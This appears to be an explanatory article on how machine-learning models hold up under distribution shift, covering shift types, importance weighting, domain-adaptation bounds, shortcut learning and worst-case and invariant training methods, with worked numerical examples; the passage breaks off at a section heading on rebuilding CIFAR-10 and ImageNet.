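# Robustness of machine-learning models to distribution shift

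## What it means for a model to hold up on new data

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns inputs into answers using a rule fitted to examples rather than written by a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and e-mail services use them to filter spam. The training examples come from particular hospitals, cameras and years, but the model is then used on other patients, with other cameras and in later years. A distribution is the pattern of probabilities from which inputs and their correct answers come, and a distribution shift is any difference between the distribution behind the training data and the one behind the data the model is used on. Robustness to distribution shift is the extent to which the model's performance holds up despite that difference.

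*Machine Learning Robustness* (Woods, 2022), written for non-specialists and published by the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, defines robustness as "the degree that a model's performance changes when using new data versus training data". Ideally the change is small. Woods gives two reasons to care. The first is trust, which depends on reliable performance and can erode when a system behaves unpredictably and nobody can easily see why. (*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) likewise starts from the premise that trusting an algorithm requires confidence in its outputs, which people usually take to mean reliability.) The second is diagnosis, since a deviation from the expected performance may indicate a malicious attack, a phenomenon the model leaves out, an undetected bias, or a significant change in the data. All four have occurred in real cases.

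In this definition, "new data" can mean fresh examples from the same source as the training data, examples from a different source, or examples that arrive long after launch. A drop in performance means something different in each case. How developers build and score a model helps explain why.

### Training, testing and use

In supervised learning, each example pairs an input x with its correct answer, or label, y. A loss function measures how wrong an answer is. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses the simplest one, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average of this loss over the whole distribution, R = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy, is the probability that the model f gets a case wrong. Developers don't have the whole distribution, so they estimate R from samples.

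Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe the usual procedure, in which developers split their data at random into training, validation and test sets. The training algorithm adjusts the model until its average loss on the training set is low. Developers use the validation set to choose settings that the algorithm does not learn, such as the size of each adjustment. They keep the test set out of training altogether, so the average loss on it gives a fair estimate of the error on new examples.

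The estimate is fair only if all examples, past and future, come independently from the same distribution. This is called the "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) assumption. Freiesleben and Grote point out that testing it statistically takes vast data sets and a lot of computation, so developers mostly judge whether it holds from what they know of the field.

The generalization gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on fresh data from the same distribution. This gap can be large even without distribution shift. Freiesleben and Grote note that deep neural networks can fit even random noise perfectly. A network that had done so would have no error on its training data but would do no better than guessing on any other data.

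Comparing in-distribution (ID) with out-of-distribution (OOD) performance means comparing a model's ordinary test score with its score on data from elsewhere. For *WILDS*, a collection of ten data sets with real-world shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a model to recognise tumour tissue using slides from some hospitals. Its accuracy was 93.2% on other slides from the same hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

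The data can also shift after launch, when the model stays the same but the population, the equipment or people's habits change. Sometimes the model itself causes the change. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that uses a model to help decide which patients to treat first. As a result, some high-risk patients stay away, and the model ends up working on a different population from the one it was trained on.

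Suppose a model has an error of 1% on its training data, 4% on its test set, 9% in its first month at a new hospital and 15% two years later. On the plain definition, its performance has changed by 14 percentage points. Three of those points are the generalization gap, five came with the move to the new hospital, and six have built up since. More training data from the original source might shrink the generalization gap but would do little about the six points that built up later. Woods's four possible causes don't include the generalization gap, although it is the most ordinary reason a model does worse on new data than on old.

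The ID–OOD comparison can also mislead because the task may be harder in the new place, as Koh and colleagues explain. Densely packed wheat heads are harder to pick out in a photograph, for example, and wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others. A model could therefore do worse on another continent's fields even if it had been trained only on them. To control for this, Koh and colleagues keep the evaluation data fixed and change the training data. On images from the new regions, a model trained with some images from those regions scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for a model trained without them. Harder fields cannot explain that difference, because both models were tested on the new regions. The tumour figures above lack this control, as they compare different hospitals' slides. Koh and colleagues also chose their data sets because performance dropped on them, and left out several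 others where a real shift did little harm, so the collection shows that shifts can hurt performance but not how often they do.

### The kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and answers factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input. P(y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs for a given answer. The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

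In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian stays the same, but brightness and contrast change. A blurred camera or more fog than the designers anticipated can have the same effect.

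In **label shift**, also known as prior probability shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of prevention lowering the infection rate while the clinical signs in those who fall ill stay the same.

In **concept drift** the relation between input and answer, P(y|x), changes, often over time. A dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 and much less so by the end of 2022, after the virus had mutated. (Freiesleben and Grote, from whom the example comes, file it under label shift. But what changed was the symptoms of infected people, and label shift requires those to stay put.)

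In **subpopulation shift**, the same groups appear in training and in use, but in different proportions. For example, a model that classifies land use from satellite images might be trained mostly on images of the Americas and then used on a much larger share of images from Africa. Since the future proportions are often unknown, Koh and colleagues score models by their performance on the group they do worst on. A model that classified online comments as toxic or harmless had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 56.0%.

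These categories overlap. If day and night images are treated as two groups, a change in their proportions is both subpopulation shift and covariate shift. Subpopulation shift can also look like concept drift when the groups need different rules. For example, the same phrase may be an insult in one community and banter in another, so a change in the communities' proportions alters P(y|x) if the community is not observed.

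Some types of shift can also damage a good model more than others. Under covariate shift, a perfect rule would stay perfect, but a real model loses accuracy because its rule is an approximation, usually a worse one where it had few training examples. Concept drift makes even a perfect rule out of date. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls it perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because it changes P(y|x), which is what a supervised model tries to estimate. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues also ranked it the hardest of the types that researchers had tackled, and they considered cases where both factors change at once impossible to solve.

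Papers use the names for types of shift inconsistently, so readers need to check which probability each one holds fixed. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(y) with P(y|x) constant. If P(y|x) is constant, P(y) can change only if P(x) does, so this definition describes covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who wrote their paper to clear up this sort of confusion, define the term correctly in the body but make the same mistake in their conclusion. Webb, Lee and colleagues use "concept shift" for any case where a model learned from one distribution has to work on another, which is close to what most others call distribution shift.

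### Two worked examples

Suppose a vision model errs on 2% of day images and 20% of night images. If 90% of its images are taken during the day, its overall error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If day and night images are equally common, its overall error is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. The overall error nearly triples even though the model and its error rates on day and night images stay the same.

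Someone who sees only the overall figure cannot tell this apart from a real deterioration. Separate figures for day and night show the difference. Anyone who knows the new proportions of day and night images can also forecast the overall figure by reweighting the old test results to match, which is the simplest case of importance weighting. This works here only because the original test set contained night images. Without them, there would be no 20% figure to include in the calculation.

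The other example concerns how much a person can rely on the answer they receive. A diagnostic test has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of people who have the disease) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of people who do not). Label shift doesn't change either figure, because each is calculated only among people with the same true disease status. The table shows the results of testing 1,000 people at three levels of prevalence, the share of people who have the disease.

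| Prevalence | Correct positives | False positives | Share of positives that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 90% |

A positive result is right nine times in ten at 50% prevalence, but only about one time in three at 5%. At the lower prevalence, the tenth of healthy people who wrongly test positive outnumber all the sick people. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would see no change, even though most patients who tested positive were now healthy.

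*Machine Learning Q and AI* describes an everyday example of the middle row: a spam filter trained on messages that were half spam, then used on real mail that is 10% spam. With the error rates assumed here, half of the messages in its spam folder would be legitimate.

### Steady performance and good performance

Accuracy in that table was stable but the usefulness of a positive result was not, so stability in one measure guarantees little about another. Performance can also be stable but poor. For example, a program that answers yes or no by tossing a coin is right half the time in any hospital and any decade.

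Some robustness scores reward models whose accuracy is low but stable. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, present one that divides accuracy on changed data by accuracy on the original data, with values near 1 counting as robust. A model that falls from 95% to 85% scores 0.89, while one that falls from 60% to 59% scores 0.98 despite being wrong on about two cases in five. Most users would want the first model. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat good performance on fresh ID data as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a meaningful analysis of robustness. Another way around the problem is to measure effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on changed data exceeds what its ordinary test accuracy would predict. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that measuring robustness through accuracy lacks any theoretical justification.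 That may be so, but nearly all the available studies report accuracy or related measures.

A model's score can also hold steady after a shift even though the model is no longer the best one for the new data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example with one input and two equally common classes, whose values form bell curves around −1.5 and +1.5, each with a variance of 0.5. The best dividing line is at 0, where the error is about 1.7%. If the upper class grows to 80% of cases, the error at 0 is still 1.7%, since by symmetry both classes have the same error rate there. But the best dividing line moves to about −0.23, where the error would be 1.3%.

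### Robust to what?

*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, found that robustness is poorly defined across the field. Freiesleben and Grote offer the most careful definition. They argue that anyone claiming robustness must specify four things: what should stay stable (the target), what will change (the modifier), the range of changes considered (the domain), and how much the target may acceptably move (the tolerance). The target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance.

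The statement "the model is robust" is neither true nor false without a specified target, modifier, domain and tolerance. For the vision model, suppose the target is overall error, which starts at 3.8%, the modifier is the share of night images, and the tolerance is five percentage points. The model is then robust over a domain where night images make up at most about 38% of the total, but not over one that extends to 50%.

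The right level of tolerance depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that screens out e-mails from fraudulent academic publishers. No one can sensibly demand robustness to everything, because every model's performance drops on some distribution. Robustness to one change also does not necessarily carry over to another. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models withstood artificial corruptions of images but not the move to a different data set.

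Safety engineers similarly define an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is supposed to work. Hodge and colleagues stress that safety claims hold only within this domain. For a car built for the European market, the domain excludes Chinese traffic signs but includes rare European ones, which the car may still misread because few training images showed them. Stating a domain therefore limits what the developer promises, but doesn't show that the model can handle everything inside it.

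### Natural change and chosen inputs

The discussion so far has covered natural shift, where the data change for reasons unrelated to the model's weak points, such as nightfall, a hospital's new scanner, or snow covering a road sign. An adversary, by contrast, picks inputs because the model gets them wrong.

The vision model errs on 20% of night images when they come from ordinary traffic. Someone who can choose the image needs only one that the model gets wrong, so for that person the error rate is effectively 100%. Natural robustness usually concerns average performance over some distribution, whereas adversarial robustness depends on the worst input the adversary can produce. The change to the input may be imperceptible. Freiesleben and Grote describe noise, invisible to the human eye, that leads a model to classify harmless moles as malignant tumours with high confidence. It may also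 be easy to see, as when sunglasses are put on a face to defeat a face detector, an example Ben Braiek and Khomh mention. Attackers do not always need access to the model's internals, because attacks that work on one model often work on others.

Good performance under natural shift is weak evidence that a model will withstand attacks. According to Freiesleben and Grote, common defences tend to work only against certain kinds of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data rather than the inputs the model receives later. If the test set comes from the same contaminated pool, the test score may look normal.

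Moreno-Torres and colleagues observe that an adversary can cause any of the shifts defined above, so the type of shift does not reveal whether anyone intended it. Some changes fall between deliberate attacks and unintended shifts. Loan applicants who learn that a credit model gives higher scores for frequent small transactions may start making them. These applicants are responding to the model without attacking it, and many may be good borrowers, but their behavior can weaken the link between small transactions and repayment that the model relied on.

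## What theory can and cannot guarantee

A hospital considering a model wants to know what error rate to expect on its own patients. Theory can sometimes give that rate, and more often an upper bound on it, but every such result depends on an assumption about how the hospital's data relate to the training data. The calculation is most direct under covariate shift.

### Reweighting the old data

Let p(x) be the distribution of inputs in training and q(x) the distribution in use. Under covariate shift both go with the same P(y|x), so the error in use is

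R_q = ∫ L(y, f(x)) P(y|x) q(x) dx dy

Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

R_q = ∫ [q(x)/p(x)] L(y, f(x)) P(y|x) p(x) dx dy

This is an average over the training distribution in which each example is weighted by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits this identity to Shimodaira (2000). The identity is useful because it needs only unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, along with labelled training data.

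The vision model described earlier had 2% error by day and 20% at night, and day images fell from 90% of the data to half. A day image therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, and a night image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.556 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 11%, as before.

Developers can use the same weights in training by multiplying each example's loss by w(x). *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) states that under covariate shift, standard methods such as maximum likelihood no longer converge on the right answer as the data grow, while weighted versions do. Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues in which unweighted training also copes with covariate shift. The results differ because Ge and colleagues assume that some setting of the model reproduces P(y|x) exactly, so the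 same setting is right wherever the inputs fall. A model too simple for that cannot match P(y|x) on both day and night images, and the weights determine which it fits better.

Weighting also makes estimates noisier. In a test set of 1,000 images with 100 taken at night, one more mistake on a night image raises the weighted error by half a percentage point. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 360, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 360 images of the new mix. If only ten of the 1,000 images were taken at night, each would have a weight of 50, one more mistake on a night image would raise the weighted error by five percentage points, and the effective sample size would be about 40. *Stratified Learning* (2021) cites earlier work in which large weights made predictions unreliable.

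A common remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which pulls the weights towards 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the choice of power as a trade-off between correcting the shift and inflating the variance. In the day and night example, a power of one half (with the weights rescaled to average 1) gives an estimated error of 6.5%. This estimate is less noisy than the fully weighted one but well below the true 11%.

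The weights q(x)/p(x) are easy to calculate when there are only two kinds of image, but for real images they must be estimated from samples of inputs with thousands of dimensions. The ratio may also have no upper limit, a case that *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses.

### Inputs that never occurred in training

Suppose the original data contained no night images. The weight for a night image would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, and the weight for a day image would be 0.5/1 = 0.5. The weighted average error over the available data would be 0.5 × 2% = 1%. If the model errs on 20% of night images, its true error is still 11%.

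The support of a distribution is the set of cases that can occur under it. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove that the weighted loss equals the true loss if the training support covers the support in use. They also prove that if it does not, and the loss function is always positive, the weighted loss underestimates the true loss for every model, because the missing cases contribute nothing to the sum.

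In one example, points of two classes are spread over a two-by-two grid of squares. The training data cover only the two squares on the left, but the model has to work on all four. Importance weighting does well in one arrangement of the classes and fails completely in another, and the training data can't be used to tell which arrangement holds on the right. A proposed solution uses a few labelled examples from the new distribution. Those that resemble the training data are used to estimate the weights, and the rest are added directly to training. With one labelled point per square, this worked in both arrangements.

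It is also hard to detect when new data contain kinds of input that the old data lacked. Fang and colleagues point out that standard tests for a difference between two data sets will come out positive after any shift, even one that introduces no new kinds of input.

### A ceiling on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do without the covariate shift assumption. A domain in their sense is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for the right answers. The source domain supplies the training data, and the target domain is where the model will work. For yes-or-no questions, they prove that every model h in a given class satisfies

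ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the model's error in the target domain and ε_S(h) is its error in the source domain, which an ordinary test set estimates.

The term ½D(S, T) is a distance between the source and target input distributions. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and the distance is the largest gap between these two shares across all pairs of models. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs because it doesn't depend on the correct answers. In practice, they approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, with higher accuracy indicating a larger distance.

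The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source error and target error that a single model in the class can reach. If h* is the model that reaches it, the proof takes three steps:

1. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Its target error is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. By the definition of the distance, that rate of disagreement is at most ½D higher than their rate of disagreement in the source domain.
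3. In the source domain, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as their source errors added together.

Adding these up gives the bound.

Measuring λ requires target labels, because λ includes the error of h* in the target domain. Someone with plenty of target labels could measure ε_T(h) directly and wouldn't need the bound. Users of the bound therefore have to assume that λ is small, meaning that one model could do well in both the source and target domains.

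The upper bound is usually far above the actual error. In the day and night example, the source error is 3.8%. Night images rise from 10% to 50% of the total, so two models that agree on every day image and disagree on every night image produce a distance of 40 points. If some model could reach 1% error in both domains, λ would be at most 2%. Adding these three terms gives a bound of about 46%, while the actual error is 11%. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every model in the class, including one that errs on every night image.

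Estimating the distance from samples adds the term 4√[(2v log 2m + log(2/δ))/m] to the bound, where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. For a linear rule with nine inputs, v is 10. With 10,000 inputs from each domain and a 5% chance of failure, this term alone is 57 percentage points, and with a million inputs it is still 7 points. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so their error bound usually exceeds 100%.

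The theory is more helpful when a few target labels are available. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues consider training on a mixture that gives weight α to target error and 1 − α to source error. The mixed error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½D + λ), so the distance D between the domains matters less as α grows. But the estimate also becomes noisier, because it relies more on the small target sample.

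### Why some link has to be assumed

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that even a cleverer algorithm would need all of these assumptions. In its first example, inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The right answer is "no" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "yes" everywhere else. The model can only choose a threshold, answering "yes" below it and "no" above it. The best threshold is 0.7, which gives wrong answers only above 0.9, on a tenth of inputs.

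Now suppose all the new inputs lie above 0.9. Importance weighting counts only the training examples in that range, all of which are "yes", and moves the threshold up to 1. If the right answer there is still "yes", weighting cuts the error from 100% to 0%. If it has become "no", the original model makes no mistakes and the reweighted one is always wrong. The labelled training data and the unlabelled new inputs are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell from them whether to reweight. In the second case, the previous section's bound on the original model's error is 110%, although its actual error is 0%.

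When reweighting fails in this example, the right answers above 0.9 have changed, which violates covariate shift. But assuming covariate shift does not solve the problem, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show by interleaving the inputs. Above 0.9, training inputs fall only on odd multiples of some tiny step and new inputs only on even multiples. No input in that range occurs in both sets, so covariate shift holds whatever the new answers are. They might all be "yes" or all "no". Any model's error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so it does no better than a coin toss in at least one of them. The theorem holds for every algorithm and any amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data. In each case, some set of right answers gives the algorithm an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

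In that construction, λ is small and the distance between the distributions is large. A similar construction, interleaved across the whole range, has a tiny distance and a large λ, and it gives the same result. By the earlier bound, a small distance and a small λ are sufficient together, but if either is missing, assuming covariate shift cannot make up for it.

The interleaved example is contrived, and assuming that nearly identical inputs have the same answer would rule it out, but this too is an assumption about the target domain that unlabelled data cannot confirm. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner prove that even under strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of these examples can be unlabelled.

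One popular approach tries to reduce the distance between domains by training a network whose internal features look the same in both. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, gives a counterexample in which the features match and the source error is low, yet adaptation can still fail. For example, a network might map night images with pedestrians onto the same features as day images of empty roads, and night images of empty roads onto the same features as day images with pedestrians. The distance between the domains and the source error could then both be zero, while every answer at night was wrong. Matching the features has reduced D but made λ large.

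### A shortcut worked through

Changes in P(y|x) often come from shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, a model might tell cows from camels using two cues. The background (grass or sand) predicts the animal correctly in 95% of training images but only 10% of images seen in deployment. The animal's shape predicts it correctly in 80% of images in both settings.

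| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 95% | 10% |
| Follow the object | 80% | 80% |

Combining the background and object cues does not help. Suppose cows and camels are equally common and the two cues err independently. When the cues disagree in the training data, the background is right 82.6% of the time. The most accurate rule on that data is therefore to follow the background every time, and the object affects only how confident the model should be. A model trained to maximise accuracy will learn this rule, and its accuracy will fall from 95% in training to 10% in use. It will also be badly overconfident. When the cues agree, its confidence will be 98.7%, but in use it will be right on only 31% of such images.

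Importance weighting would not reveal the problem, because it corrects for how often each combination of cues occurs, and here how each combination relates to the correct label has changed. The cues agree on 77% of training images and on 26% of images in use. Reweighting the old results to the new proportions gives a forecast accuracy of 0.26 × 98.7% + 0.74 × 82.6% = 87%, but the actual accuracy is 10%.

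A model that predicts from the background does better than one that predicts from the object as long as the background still indicates the correct label more than 80% of the time.

### Shortcuts in easy tasks

In this example the object cue is imperfect, so the background adds information. That is one established explanation of why models learn shortcuts, and another is that a shortcut can be simpler to learn than the real cue. But Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, note that models also use shortcuts when the object alone determines the answer. They study deliberately easy tasks in which a simple linear rule on the object features predicts the answer perfectly, the background takes only two values, and within each class the background is independent of the object's appearance. Models trained in the ordinary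 way still rely on the background, for two separate reasons.

One reason a classifier may use the background of an image as well as the object is what Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. It concerns the max-margin classifier, the linear rule with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, tends towards this rule when a linear rule can separate the classes. In data sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, they found that a rule needs larger weights to fit more examples. A rule that uses only the object has to fit every example with the object features. When most training images show cows on grass or camels on sand, a rule that also puts some weight on the background can use it to fit those images. The object features then mainly have to fit the few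 exceptions, which takes much smaller weights, so the max-margin classifier uses the background.

The size of the effect depends on r, the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions divided by the size needed to fit everything, using object features alone. With the background coded as +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Switching the background then changes an example's score by at least 1.2, which is enough to turn a correct score of 1 into a wrong one of −0.2. As the correlation between background and answer disappears, r approaches 1 and w must approach 0.

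The other reason, a statistical skew, arises because training stops after a finite time. Gradient descent at first treats all examples about equally, which pushes the background weight up in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in which the background matches the answer. At p = 0.95, that is 90% of the largest possible push. Later steps could undo this, but they shrink as the model fits the data better. The influence of the background relative to the object falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving its level at step 1,000 would take until about step 1,000,000.

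To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues started with a data set in which the shortcut was uninformative. They then duplicated the images in which the shortcut matched the answer until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates leave the geometry unchanged because they add no new points to fit. Even so, neural networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut than those trained on the original data.

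Linear models trained on these easy tasks do not rely on the background when both skews are absent. Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks on real tasks to fail in other ways too, so removing the skews may not be enough there.

### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimises average loss over the training data, so a rare group has little influence on the result. Distributionally robust optimization instead chooses the model whose worst result over a set of distributions 𝔻 is best:

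minimise over h: max over D in 𝔻 of L_D(h)

where L_D(h) is the model's error, or average loss, on distribution D. The set might contain one distribution for each known group, or every distribution within some distance of the training data.

Suppose developers can choose between the original vision model, with errors of 2% by day and 20% at night, and a second model with errors of 6% and 8%. On the original mix of nine day images to one night image, the original model has the lower average error, at 3.8% against 6.2%. Under the worst-case objective, the second model is better, because its higher error is 8% rather than 20%. As long as the error within each group stays the same, the second model's average error will be between 6% and 8% for any future mix of day and night images. With equal numbers of each, it is 7%, against 11% for the original.

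In the cows and camels example, the worst-case objective requires splitting the images into two groups, those whose background matches the animal and those whose background doesn't. A classifier that relies on the background is 100% accurate on the first group and 0% on the second, while one that relies on the animal is 80% accurate on both. The objective therefore selects the classifier that relies on the animal. But someone has to know which group each image belongs to, so they must already suspect the shortcut.

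The guarantee covers only the distributions in the set. If the set contains only day and night images, the guarantee does not extend to snow. A very broad set leads to a cautious model that does worse under ordinary conditions. The objective also depends on true error rates, which developers have to estimate from training data. A large network that fits every training example has no training errors in any group, so developers cannot tell from its training results whether it will do much worse on new images from one group.

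### Relations that hold in every environment

Invariant prediction uses data collected in several environments, such as different hospitals or countries, and keeps only the relations that are the same in all of them. The hope is that these will also hold in the next environment. In 2019 Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective called invariant risk minimization (IRM). The model has a part Φ that extracts features from the input and a final rule w that turns them into an answer. IRM seeks to

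minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best final rule on top of Φ in every environment e

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The constraint is hard to impose exactly, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + κ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

The gradient measures how much an environment's loss changes when the model's outputs are scaled slightly, and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

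Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of images from one country and 85% from another, while predictions based on the object are right 80% of the time in both. A model that uses the background should be 95% confident in one country and 85% confident in the other, so no single final rule based on the background is best in both, and the background fails the constraint. This works only if the loss function scores confidence. If it counted only right and wrong answers, "follow the background" would be the best rule in both countries and would satisfy the constraint.

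If the background were right 95% of the time in both countries, the constraint would not rule it out. IRM would then use the background rather than the object, because the background predicts better, and the model would fail as an ordinary model would once the background changed. A relation that holds in every training environment may still fail in a new one. The penalty is also weaker than the constraint it replaces, since it tests only whether rescaling the outputs would help, not whether a quite different final rule would do better.

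### When a program can find the invariant cues

Invariant methods have helped in some trials but not in others. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether these methods could fail even when the data contain enough information to identify the invariant cues. They study linear models with normally distributed data that have d feature dimensions, k of which are invariant. The parameter γ measures how much the shortcuts vary between environments.

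When environments differ only in how the shortcuts relate to the answer, and that relation turns out to be the same in all of them, no amount of data can identify the invariant cues. This is the case of the two countries with identical backgrounds. When the relation does vary, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments. Halving the variation quadruples the number of examples required. In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly selected from 20% to 100%. For someone collecting data, a few very different hospitals may therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

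The formula assumes that the environments expose every direction in which shortcuts can vary. To ensure this, Zhou and colleagues use a condition that requires at least d − k + 1 environments, so 16 shortcut dimensions would require 17. Fewer can suffice when the shortcuts have a simpler structure, but the requirement is hard to meet with data from three or four sites.

Finding the invariant cue can also take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems where a program that checks every possibility finds the cue from a manageable number of examples, but no fast program can do so from that many examples if an unproven assumption about the difficulty of a certain search problem holds. ("Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive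 search. But the number of combinations that exhaustive search must check grows quickly, from 4,845 when choosing 4 features out of 20 to about 10⁴² when choosing 40 out of 200. The result concerns the worst case, and Zhou and colleagues also identify conditions under which fast methods do nearly as well as possible, for example when simple correlations are stable for the invariant features and vary for the shortcuts.

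### Bounding error from causal assumptions

In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) derive an upper limit on error in a new domain from assumptions about what causes what. In their example, ten yes-or-no causes and some random noise together determine the answer. A variable W records the noise, but less reliably in some domains than in others. Another variable, Z, is an effect of the answer and is produced in the same way in every domain. The table shows the errors of three models.

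| Information used | Error in training domain 1 | Error in training domain 2 | Error in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The model with the lowest training error does little better than guessing in the new domain. The model that uses only causes is perfectly stable, which is the aim of invariant prediction, but it is wrong five times as often in the new domain as the model that uses Z. Z's relation to the answer varies slightly between domains, so requiring exactly the same relation everywhere would exclude it.

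Calculating the ceiling starts with a diagram of which variables affect which, marked to show the mechanisms that may differ in the new domain. A program then searches the causal models that fit both the diagram and the training data for the one in which the predictor does worst. The search is small when there is one yes-or-no input and one yes-or-no answer. The input has two possible values, and there are four possible rules for turning it into an answer (always yes, always no, copy it or reverse it). Eight probabilities, one for each pairing of value and rule, can therefore describe any possible model, even if a hidden factor affects both input and answer. If the diagram shows that the new domain shares a mechanism with an old one, the matching probabilities must be equal. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the mechanisms with neural networks and search by gradient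 descent. They also give a procedure for finding the predictor with the lowest ceiling.

The ceiling depends on the diagram being correct, and it can be too low if a mechanism is wrongly marked as unchanged. Jalaldoust and colleagues also assume that every combination of values has some chance of occurring in every domain, which excludes the new kinds of input on which importance weighting fails. When the diagram and the training distributions don't determine the error in the new domain, collecting more examples from the old domains cannot determine it.

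## Fresh test sets built to match old benchmarks

The error bounds in the previous section grow with the distance between old and new data. Researchers can try to reduce that distance to almost nothing by going back to the source of a well-known benchmark (a public data set on which many teams compare models) and repeating the steps that produced its test set. They then run existing models on the new test set. A model that scored 93% on the old test set should score about 93% on the new one.

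This design tests whether a model gets a similar score on new data collected in the same way. It can't show how well the model will perform in use, because a hospital or a factory won't get its images from the same website or discard the ones that annotators found unclear. But if a model loses accuracy even on a closely matched test set, there is little reason to expect it to reach its old score on other data.

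Test-set reuse was the main reason to fear that scores would drop on fresh test sets. By 2018, developers had been tuning and choosing models on the same public test images for almost a decade. Their models might have fit those particular images, a problem called adaptive overfitting, and the scores might no longer have been fair estimates of accuracy. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of 90%. On 10,000 test images, chance spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so if their mistakes are independent, the best model will score about 91%. Reporting that score would overstate the model's accuracy by about a point. Repeated tuning in response to test scores could add more.

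### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

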